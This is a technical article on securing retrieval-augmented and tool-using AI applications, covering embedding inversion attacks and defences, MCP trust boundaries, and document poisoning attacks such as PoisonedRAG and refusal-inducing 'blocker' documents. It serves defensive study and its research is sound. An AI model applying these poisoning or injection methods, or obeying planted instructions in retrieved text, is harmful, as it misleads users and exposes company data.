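# Security of generative AI applications built on embeddings, retrieval and tool-using agents

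## How applications use embeddings, retrieval and tools

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Used alone, it has two limits that matter to a business. It cannot access anything outside its training data, such as last week's events or the company's private documents, and it cannot do anything except write. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the model lists the steps, while the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. Developers work around both limits by building an application around the model.

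An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt before the model answers. A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, such as searching mail or creating a ticket. Attackers can copy the stored text, tamper with the documents or misuse the functions, none of which a plain chatbot has. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) cites industry figures that put enterprise use of RAG above 50% in 2024, up from 31% a year earlier.

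Suppose a company runs a helpdesk assistant for its staff. The assistant searches internal documents (policies, manuals, old tickets), reads mail sent to the helpdesk address, remembers past sessions, and can send email and create tickets. An employee writes that her VPN, the encrypted connection she uses to reach the company network from home, stopped working after she changed her password, and asks what to do.

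### From documents to vectors

Well before she asks her question, an indexing job reads each document and cuts it into chunks, which are passages that the system embeds and retrieves as single units. The job sends each chunk to an embedding model, a neural network that is typically much smaller than the language model, and gets back a list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. It then writes the chunk and its vector to a vector store, a database that holds embeddings and returns those closest to a query.

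Subramaniam and Fowler (2025) describe this sequence in *Emerging Patterns in Building GenAI Products*, drawing on their work with software clients. The store keeps the text of each chunk along with its embedding, because the application needs the text to build the prompt. This matters for security because a company that indexes its documents this way has made a second copy of them, in a system that may have different administrators and access rules from the file server.

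An embedding is a lossy compression of its input. Subramaniam and Fowler give the example of a 1280 by 960 pixel photograph, which holds over 3.6 million colour values. Their embedding model turns it into 768 numbers. Text goes through the same process.

### Finding the nearest chunks

When the employee's question arrives, the application runs it through the same embedding model and asks the store for the chunks whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query q and a chunk d,

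cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q · d is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The value runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for the same direction. Because the formula divides by both lengths, only direction counts.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The question's embedding is (1, 0), and the store holds three chunks.

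| Chunk | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring VPN access after a password change | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 |
| How to change your password | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Canteen opening hours | (0, 1) | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 | 0 |

The query and the chunks all have length 1, so the division changes nothing. Top-k retrieval returns the k chunks with the highest similarity. With k = 2, the application gets the VPN chunk and the password chunk and leaves out the canteen chunk.

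The ranking is only relative, so a store with nothing useful in it still returns k chunks unless the developer sets a minimum score. With k = 3, the canteen hours would have gone into the prompt despite a similarity of 0. The minimum is hard to choose because a poor match can score well above 0, the score that is supposed to mean "unrelated". When Subramaniam and Fowler compared one photograph of an apple with other photographs, two more apples scored 0.92 and 0.84, and a burger scored 0.59. To find a sensible cut-off, the developer has to run trials with the company's own documents and embedding model.

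Cosine similarity compares content, so the score doesn't depend on who wrote a chunk, whether it is accurate, how old it is or whether the reader is allowed to see it. A page edited by a stranger can score as high as one from the IT department. A developer who wants any of those factors to count has to add a separate check.

In a large store, comparing the query with every vector takes too long, so these stores use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is faster but can miss a chunk that belongs in the top k. Subramaniam and Fowler advise using ordinary databases rather than embeddings for exact matches and numerical comparisons, so if the employee asks about a ticket by its number, the assistant should look the number up in a database.

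### What the model reads

The application now assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads at one step. For the VPN question, it contains the developer's instructions, the question, the two chunks, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps a note from an earlier session recording which laptop the employee uses. Subramaniam and Fowler's template starts with the user's question, followed by the retrieved text under a label, and then instructions to answer from that text and to say so if it is insufficient.

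Those labels are just more text. The model reads the whole context as one sequence, and nothing in the format forces it to treat a retrieved sentence as information and a developer's sentence as an instruction. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, an attack that changes what the model does through instructions placed in content it reads rather than typed by its user.

If the two chunks contain the answer, the model writes it out and the exchange ends. A system that only does RAG stops there.

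### Tool calls and the agent loop

Suppose the manual says that IT staff must reset the account by hand, so the employee needs a ticket. The application has sent the model a list of tools along with her question. Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* explains that each entry in such a list has a name, a description and a parameter schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. A ticket tool might take a title, a description and a priority. The model can output structured data instead of prose, naming the tool and filling in those values. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* gives the example of a weather lookup, in which the model outputs the function's name with "Boston" as the location, and the application runs the function and sends the result back to the model.

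The model proposes a call by writing text in an agreed format. Ordinary code written by a developer reads that text, checks it and contacts the ticket system with the application's own credentials. The model has no connection to the ticket system and needs no password for it. If the model writes "I have created a ticket" without proposing a call, no ticket is created.

That makes the code in the middle the natural place for any rule that must hold whatever the model writes. TYPO3's *Tool/function calling*, which documents an extension to a web publishing system, describes a gate that admits or denies each proposed call. Calls that would write data also wait for approval before they run. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" from a security point of view, and says the application must validate its output before execution.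 If the developer leaves out this check, the application runs every call the model proposes.

Once the ticket exists, the application adds its number to the context and calls the model again. The model may answer now, or it may propose another call. This is what makes the assistant an agent: a language model run in a loop in which it chooses tool calls, reads their results and continues. In Dehghantanha's outline the loop goes from planning to selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, and it repeats until the system has met the goal, used up its budget or refused. In an agent, the document search is often a tool as well, so the whole VPN request might run like this:

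1. The model reads the question and proposes a document search.
2. The code runs the search and adds the two nearest chunks to the context.
3. The model reads them and proposes a ticket.
4. The code checks the arguments, creates the ticket and adds its number to the context.
5. The model proposes a confirmation email to the employee, and the code sends it.
6. The model writes its final answer, and the application saves a short note of the session.

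Text that enters the context at step 2 is still there at step 5, so a sentence in a retrieved chunk can affect the email that the assistant sends, even though no one involved in the request wrote that sentence. The note from step 6 can make the effect last longer, since the application may load it into a session a month later.

Incoming mail starts the same loop without a request from an employee, so anyone who has the helpdesk's address can start a run of the agent. The application fetches the message and puts its text in the context, and the model's output determines whether the agent replies, opens a ticket or does nothing.

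The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the parts of such a system as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The helpdesk assistant has all five.

### Plugins and the Model Context Protocol

The company can write its own ticket tool or install a plugin, a packaged set of tools with its own code, descriptions and credentials, often from a third party. Many plugins now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI applications to servers that offer tools and data. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) called it the "de facto standard" for communication among AI services. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development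 kits. Automated builds inflate download counts, so they are a poor guide to the number of live systems, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three roles. The host is the application, here the helpdesk assistant. It creates internal clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The servers provide the tools, so the assistant might use one server for tickets and another for mail. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the messages between clients and servers. A client requests a server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the server a call with the arguments and passes the result back to the model.

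Whoever runs the server writes the descriptions that the model reads when it chooses a tool. The specification partly addresses this by requiring clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are the server's statements about how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they trust the server.

By design, the full conversation stays with the host. Each server should receive only the information it needs, and no server should be able to see into another. The NSA nevertheless warns that a client may share messages freely with several servers at once. This can happen because the isolation is a design principle that the host's developer has to implement. Human approval is also left to the developer, since the specification says that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards means that this is recommended but not required. The NSA quotes the protocol's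 documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

Some of the NSA's criticism concerns an older design, because its paper came out two months before the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. Every request now carries its own version and capability details. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished ticket, can return an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance for tool designers, this identifier grants no rights where callers log in, so the server should check the caller's authorization on every call. Without that check, anyone who supplied the right identifier could open the ticket.

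### Trust boundaries and attackers

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The helpdesk assistant has a good many of them:

- The question comes from an employee who has an account but no administrator's rights.
- The chunks come from documents that many colleagues can edit.
- The incoming mail can come from anyone.
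- The model's output passes to code that holds credentials.
- Calls go out to a plugin, and the plugin's results come back into the context.
- Notes from earlier sessions return with whatever those sessions contained.

Dehghantanha uses the term "trusted computing base" for the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. It includes the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions, the machinery that executes tools, the storage for secrets, and the indexing pipeline and stores for the company's own documents. It excludes user input, outside content and plugin output. The document store belongs to the trusted base because the company depends on it, but storing a document there does not make the document safe. Ward and Harguess note that a well-meaning employee can unknowingly upload a compromised file.

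Security engineers use three properties to describe the harm an attacker can do. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay free of unauthorized changes. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. On the helpdesk, a leaked personnel file breaches confidentiality, a doctored VPN manual breaches integrity, and a flood of messages that uses up the month's budget for model calls breaches availability.

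Least privilege, the principle of giving each person or component only the permissions its task requires, limits all of these harms. A tool that creates tickets does not need permission to delete them, and an email tool for a staff helpdesk may never need to write to an outside address. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends limiting agents in general to the minimum permissions that their approved tasks require. In stricter joint guidance, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads both internal files and strangers' mail is hard to reconcile with that advice.

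An ordinary user might attack the helpdesk through the chat, where she can type anything. She may try to extract documents she has no right to read, or to get the assistant to do something that it has permission to do and she does not. If she succeeds, the assistant has acted as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If she can also edit the documents in the index, she is in a stronger position. Ward and Harguess break the poisoning of a RAG system into steps and find that an insider can skip the first five, in which an outsider does reconnaissance, preparation and discovery.

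An outsider who can email the helpdesk, or edit a web page that the assistant reads, can attack without an account. The attacker writes hostile text and waits for the assistant to retrieve it. Dehghantanha considers the attacker's position particularly insidious because the employee whose request retrieves the text may not know it is hostile.

A plugin author controls the plugin's code, tool descriptions and results, all of which the company has chosen to let into its application. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plugin that works normally until certain prompts appear, then uses the agent's privileges to carry out unauthorized actions. Someone who breaks into an honest supplier's plugin or service gains much the same control.

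The last attacker has a copy of the vector store, perhaps from a stray backup or a breach at the hosting company. Prompt filters and tool-call checks can't stop this attacker, who never sends the assistant a message. If the copy includes the chunks' text, the attacker can read it. If it holds only the vectors, the damage depends on how much of the text the attacker can reconstruct from them.

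## Recovering text from stored embeddings

A vector store doesn't have to hold any text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, describe companies that send only vectors to a hosted database. The database returns the index of the matching document, and the company's own software looks up the text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) point out in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that other organisations keep only the embeddings to comply with data-minimisation policies. Both arrangements rely on the belief that embeddings are safe to store because they are only numbers.

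An embedding model gives the same text practically the same vector every time, and many companies use one of a few popular models that anyone can query. An attacker who holds a stored vector can therefore embed guesses at the original text and measure how close each one comes, even though embedding discards information and nobody can read a vector by looking at it.

### What an attacker can learn from a vector

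Suppose someone has copied the helpdesk's vectors, without the text, and knows which embedding model produced them.

An attacker may only want to learn something about a text, such as who wrote it or its topic, which is called attribute inference. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) trained a classifier to predict who wrote a sentence from its embedding, using books by 100 to 800 authors and 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. With the most revealing embeddings, it identified authors 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier style analysis methods. An attacker with a few dozen emails from each of several employees could try to work out which of them wrote an anonymous complaint from its embedding.

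Topics can be easier to recover, because the attacker can embed the names of candidate topics and see which lies nearest to the stolen vector, without any labelled examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), using patient records and a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. When they embedded the descriptions with the same model that had produced the vectors, at least one of the ten nearest descriptions was correct for 76% to 100% of the records, depending on the model.

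An attacker who already has a text, say a leaked memo, can check whether the store contains it by embedding the memo and looking for a matching vector. Morris and colleagues treat a cosine of exactly 1 as confirmation that two texts are identical, and saw no sign in their experiments that different texts collide. The check requires the vectors, access to the embedding model and the exact wording of the chunk. If the attacker splits the memo at different points than the indexing job did, the similarity will be high but below 1. Someone without the vectors can try a similar test through a chatbot's answers, but that is an attack on retrieval rather than on the store. Song and Raghunathan use "membership inference" to mean inferring whether a text was in the embedding model's training data, which is a separate question.

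Reconstructing the text itself is called embedding inversion. Most methods require the vectors plus either query access to the embedding model or a set of paired examples, meaning texts together with their vectors from the same model. Query access usually supplies the pairs too, because the attacker can embed any amount of public text. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens at $35 in 2023 prices. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

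### Guessing and correcting

Song and Raghunathan trained a model to predict the words in a sentence, but not their order, from the sentence's vector. It recovered roughly 50% to 70% of the words across several embedding models. Recovery fell by only a few points when they trained the model on Wikipedia instead of on books like the targets. Without word order, an attacker can't tell "the mail server is down, the VPN is fine" from the reverse, but a list containing an employee's name, "dismissal" and "March" might be enough.

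Morris and colleagues went after the full text. If φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen vector, the attacker wants the text

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

which is the text whose own embedding points most nearly in the direction of e. Trying every text is hopeless: with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are about 10¹⁴³ sequences of 32 tokens. Their method, Vec2Text, searches by correction instead:

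1. A language model trained on paired examples writes a first guess from the stolen vector.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. A second trained model takes the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker embeds the new text and repeats the correction while the similarity keeps rising.

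In one example, the target was a sentence from Wikipedia about a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birth date and town, and scored 0.85. The third guess had every fact right but was missing one comma, and the fourth matched the target exactly.

Most of the method's accuracy comes from comparing the guess's embedding with the stored one in each round. After 50 rounds, the method recovered 52.0% of one set of texts exactly, up from 1.5% at the start. When Morris and colleagues trained a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them again, it recovered only 4.2%.

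### How much text comes back

Adding a wider search, which keeps several candidate corrections alive in each round, gave their best results:

| Embedding model | Text | Average length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0% |

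The drop in the last row overstates how much of the text was lost, because a reconstruction with a single wrong comma doesn't count as exact recovery. Reconstructions of the 81-token passages still scored 84 out of 100 for overlap with the original tokens. On unfamiliar collections with texts of around 125 tokens, or nearly 100 words, the overlap fell to between 52 and 65.

A partial reconstruction can also expose sensitive details. Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of hospital notes, each cut to 32 tokens and containing an invented patient name. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names.

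Elaasar and Lopes have since run the same method against two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about a dozen words, with 800 in each category. They allowed five rounds of correction and no wider search, and they ignored differences in capitalisation and surrounding spaces. These are the shares of texts that they recovered exactly:

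| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

GTR-base was the easiest target in 2023 and the hardest here, so the figures depend heavily on how the attacker trains and searches. The health figure may also be inflated, because many of those texts are stock questions about symptoms that a language model might guess from common phrasing alone. Elaasar and Lopes ran no comparison without the vectors to measure that effect, and they trained each attack only once. Still, newer commercial models clearly don't block inversion, and an attacker who ran more than five rounds could get better results.

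Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 61 hours on five graphics cards. An attacker needs to train it only once for each embedding model, because the trained attack works on any store of vectors from that model.

These results don't cover the long chunks that many real systems store. Morris and colleagues tested nothing over 128 tokens, while embedding models accept thousands. The trend suggests that exact recovery from a 500-token chunk would be very rare, but it is weak evidence about whether names or topics could be recovered. The size of the vector is not an obvious barrier either. *Memory Tokens* (2025) fitted passages of about 200 tokens into single vectors and recovered them word for word. Those vectors were optimised to hold the text, unlike ordinary embeddings, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker could recover from an ordinary embedding.

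### Attacks that require less

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows how an attacker can identify an application's undisclosed embedding model when the documents are public and the application reveals which ones it retrieved. The attacker runs a query through several candidate models on their own computer and checks which one returns the same documents as the target. In a test with 13 open models and three documents per query, each of the 11 random strings of letters used as queries was enough to identify the right model.

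Setting a minimum similarity for retrieval helps against this. A threshold of 0.5 made all the random strings ineffective. At 0.6, only 194 ordinary questions revealed the embedding model, down from 1,249. The effect on retrieval depends on the embedding model. At 0.6, e5-large-v2 still found as many relevant documents as before, but LaBSE found only 2% of them in its first 1,000 results, down from 54%.

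Other researchers have reduced what the inversion itself requires. This comparison draws on Raelijohn and colleagues, with the last row from Jha and colleagues:

| Attack | Queries to the victim's embedding model | Other data from that model | Trains a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text (2023) | Yes | Many paired examples | Yes |
| TEIA (2024) | No | A few leaked pairs | Yes |
| ALGEN (2025) | Yes | A few leaked vectors | Yes |
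| ZSinvert (2025) | Yes | None | No |
| Zero2Text (2026) | Yes | None | No |
| vec2vec (2025) | No | Many vectors, no text | Yes |

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, a zero-shot method, which means the attacker doesn't have to train anything for the particular embedding model. An ordinary language model writes candidate texts, and their similarity to the stolen vector guides its choices. The paper claims that ZSinvert recovers the key meaning of the text, rather than the word-for-word copies that Vec2Text produces. TEIA also loses accuracy by working independently of the target model. In one test on OpenAI embeddings, it scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which a perfect copy scores 1.

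Jha and colleagues' vec2vec removes both the queries and the pairs. The attacker has a pile of vectors from an unknown model and makes another pile, from unrelated texts, with a model of their own. A neural network then learns to translate vectors from the unknown space into the known one. During training, it has to meet several conditions at once:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
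- Translating a vector there and back should return it to roughly where it started.
- The similarities among translated vectors should fit the pattern of the target space.

This can only work if different embedding models arrange meanings in much the same way. Jha and colleagues conjecture that they do, and their results on general text support this. They matched translated vectors to the correct partner among 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Once the vectors are in a known space, the attacker can use the zero-shot methods above. With the best pairs of models, this extracted some information from 80% of 50 corporate emails, as judged by a language model. The output is rough. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a broken sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

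The method was much weaker on specialised text. For two pairs of models, it matched only 1% of medical records correctly. Between models built on different underlying networks, the disease test succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, far below the results with the right model. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best attempt. Training also needs many vectors. For one pair of models, the method got 81% of matches correct with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, but only 1% with 10,000.

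Before it was tested on the emails and medical records, the translator had already trained on a million vectors of general text from the same "unknown" model. Someone who steals the helpdesk's store gets only its vectors, and a small company may have too few to train a translator. The attack is therefore a serious concern for large stores and hosting providers, but a fairly remote one for a store of a few thousand chunks. If the store uses a popular embedding model, the attacker doesn't need a translator, because they can query the model directly.

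Inversion is also spreading beyond text. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) applies it to search indexes built from images of document pages.

### Noise and reduced precision

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every entry of a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects search and inversion on GTR-base with 32-token texts. NDCG@10 scores how well a search ranks its first ten results, and BLEU scores how closely a reconstruction matches the original wording, with 100 for a perfect match.

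| Noise level | Search (NDCG@10) | Inversion (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, the search loses 2% of its quality and the inversion loses most of its accuracy. At 0.1, the search stops working. The useful range is so narrow because independent noise of size λ in each of d entries has a total length of about λ√d and lies almost at right angles to the vector. For a vector of length 1, the cosine between the clean and noisy versions is therefore about 1/√(1 + λ²d). With 768 entries, the cosine is 0.96 at a noise level of 0.01 and 0.34 at 0.1.

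Adding noise stops an attacker who runs a ready-made inversion model trained on clean vectors. An attacker who knows about the noise could train on noisy vectors, which Morris and colleagues did not test. They also warn that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out coarser inferences, such as the kind of treatment a patient received. Noise also can't do much against someone checking whether a known text is stored, because that check is itself a search and works as long as the company's own searches do.

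Many stores save space by keeping each vector entry as an 8-bit integer. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) found that the usual form of 8-bit storage left cosine similarities unchanged to three decimal places. An attacker therefore gets almost the same vector, so there is little reason to expect this storage to protect the text. Coarser compression and shorter vectors may do more. Elaasar and Lopes suggest testing shorter vectors but did not do so, and their comparison can't isolate the effect of length because their three models differ in much more than that.

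Whoever trains the embedding model can also train it to resist these attacks. Song and Raghunathan trained models to be useful while making a simulated attacker fail, which reduced inversion by 30% and authorship inference by 80%, with slightly worse performance on other language tasks. Of the defences here, this one reduces attribute inference the most. A company that rents its embedding model can't use this defence.

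### Encryption and secret transformations

Encryption at rest scrambles the files on disk, so someone who steals a drive or backup without the key can't read the vectors. It doesn't reduce search quality, because the database decrypts the vectors before comparing them. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against a hosting company's administrator who can read the running database, or an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

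Encryption can help with deletion. Some vector databases mark a deleted vector as gone but leave it in storage. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that an attacker can still invert such a vector, and proposes encrypting vectors under keys that change periodically and destroying the old keys.

Several schemes try to hide the vectors from the database while it searches them. One, which *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) lists among existing defences, multiplies every vector by a secret number. Searching still works because cosine similarity ignores length, but an attacker can remove the effect of the secret number by dividing each vector by its own length.

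A secret rotation is a better defence. If T is a rotation matrix, then (Tq) · (Td) = q · d, so rotating both the queries and the chunks preserves every similarity exactly. *Ghost Vectors* tested this on 500 deleted vectors. Inversion scored 0.073 on ROUGE-L against the rotated vectors and 0.207 against unprotected ones. The score rose to 0.215 after the researchers read T from the server's configuration and reversed the rotation. The defence therefore works against an attacker who has only the vectors, provided T is stored elsewhere. A rotated store is also an unfamiliar embedding space, which is the kind of problem vec2vec addresses, so a very large store may be less safe than the 0.073 score suggests.

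Other transformations disguise the vectors more but make search somewhat less accurate. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) aligns one embedding space with another and searches with transformed vectors. Vec2Text's ROUGE-L score fell to between 16% and 30% of its original level, while the search lost about 1% of the relevant documents among its first 300 results. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) reports that BLEU fell from 83.0 to 12.4 and that the scheme added about 15 milliseconds of computation for a batch of 128 queries. With stronger settings, the application must retrieve more chunks to be sure of including the right ones. Both schemes are meant to keep a curious database provider from reconstructing documents, but the provider can still see which vectors lie close together and so learn which documents are alike.

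Homomorphic encryption goes furthest by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result without holding the key. In *PRAG* (2026), the client encrypts each vector before uploading it, and the server groups the encrypted vectors and builds its search index from them. The server sends encrypted averages of each group back to the client, which decrypts them to guide later searches. This protects the vectors from the hosting company and anyone who breaks into its servers, as long as the client's key stays safe.

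*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, identifies the computing and communication overhead of this protection as a bottleneck for large databases with many simultaneous searches. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) tested candidate sets of limited size rather than full document collections because of the computation required. A company with a large database will probably have to rely on ordinary access control for now. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access and retention rules as the text they came from. For the helpdesk, this means that only people cleared to read the personnel files should be able to export the files' vectors.

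## Planted documents and poisoned agent memory

Poisoning means adding or altering stored content so that a system later retrieves it and answers or acts wrongly. For example, an attacker who can add documents to the helpdesk assistant's index could plant a page saying that employees who lose VPN access after a password change must confirm the new password on a website that the attacker runs. If the assistant retrieves the page and repeats it, employees who follow its advice will give the attacker their passwords. This page only makes a false claim, but planted text can also give the model commands, which makes it an indirect prompt injection.

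### The two conditions

For an attack to work, a planted text must rank among the k chunks nearest to the question and then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

In the earlier example, the VPN question had the vector (1, 0) and the application retrieved the two nearest chunks. Suppose the planted page has the vector (0.96, 0.28), which also has length 1. Its similarity to the question is 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96.

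| Chunk | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 0.96 | – | 1 |
| Restoring VPN access after a password change | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| How to change your password | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Canteen opening hours | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The planted page pushes the password chunk out of the top two. The genuine VPN chunk stays in, so the model receives conflicting information and may still answer correctly. If the attacker plants a second page that scores above 0.8, the genuine chunk drops out too, and the model receives only the two planted pages.

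A planted text rarely works unless it both ranks well in the search results and steers the model. Zou and colleagues showed this on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that they paired with a store of Wikipedia passages. Texts built only to rank well took nearly all the places in the results, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions. Texts built only to steer the model never reached the results, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 2%. Texts that made a plausible case for the false answer, with no special effort to rank well, succeeded for 69%. An attacker may therefore not need to know anything about embeddings. A false page about VPN access, for example, is already close to the questions people ask about VPN access.

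### Reaching the top of the results

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied only the retrieval condition. They built short passages, each meant to rank highly for a group of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. They planted these among 2.6 million Wikipedia passages and counted the attack as successful when at least one reached the top 20 results.

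| Embedding model | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, still under 0.02% of the store, the attack succeeded for at least half of the questions on each of these models. The passages also worked in other stores. At least one of 50 passages built for Contriever with the Wikipedia questions reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection and 97.2% in a collection drawn from the forum Quora.

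The attacker needs the embedding model's weights, and the passages rarely work on other models. Those built for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on its further-trained version, and never on a different family of models. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore helps, although Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes identify an open model from the documents it retrieves. The passages also read unnaturally, so a simple filter can catch many of them. Success rates measured over the top 20 results overstate the danger to an application that retrieves only five chunks.

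### Changing the answer

Zou and colleagues went on to build texts that meet both conditions. From each of three collections they took 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a false answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five chunks. In what they call the black-box setting, the attacker knows the question but can't see the stored documents or query either the embedding model or the language model. In the white-box setting, the attacker also has the embedding model's weights. These are the attack success rates with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers:

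| Collection | Texts in the store | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

Having the weights did not improve this attack, which makes it far more practical than Zhong and colleagues'. When Zou and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions. A large store offers little protection because a planted text competes only with the few passages near the question.

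The attack is also hard to notice. The black-box texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers. A company that tests its assistant with a sample of ordinary questions would probably see nothing wrong.

The set-up favours the attacker, though, because it plants five texts per question and retrieves five. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model seldom received a true passage. The headline figures therefore mostly measure whether a model repeats a claim when all the retrieved texts agree. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) sets a harder task by allowing only one planted text per question. Both versions of its method, CorruptRAG, still manipulated answers on several collections.

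### Making the system refuse

Some attackers want the system to give no answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. The attacker plants a single "blocker" document. A model that reads this document replies that it lacks the information, that an answer would be unsafe, or that it can't provide false information. Models often decline questions for these reasons, and a refusal contains no claim that a user could check, so few users would suspect an attack.

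In tests, the system retrieved the blocker document for over 97% of the target questions and never for unrelated ones. Unlike PoisonedRAG's five texts, a single blocker leaves most of the places in the retrieved results to genuine documents and must work despite them. Models that scored higher on existing safety tests were more vulnerable, which makes sense because the attack exploits a model's readiness to decline.

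The attacker has to know the exact wording of the question and be able to edit one document, but doesn't need to know which models the system uses. One of the three methods that Shafran and colleagues tested improves the blocker document by trial and error, in up to 1,000 rounds of 32 new versions each. Each version must be indexed before the attacker can test it, so the attack could take up to 32,000 edits and require asking the same question 32,000 times. A company can make this impractical by delaying indexing, limiting edits or watching for repeated questions. These measures wouldn't stop the other two methods, which prepare the document without querying the target.

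### Larger stores of correct text, other search methods and newer models

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model and five retrieved chunks. They then added more correct passages to each collection, first a medium amount and then a large one. On Natural Questions, the attack success rates changed as follows:

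| Attack | Original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Blocker built by trial and error | 59% | 1% | 1% |

PoisonedRAG's attack success rate starts at 62% here instead of 97%. Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, and Zhang and colleagues think the resulting change of language model probably explains the lower rate.

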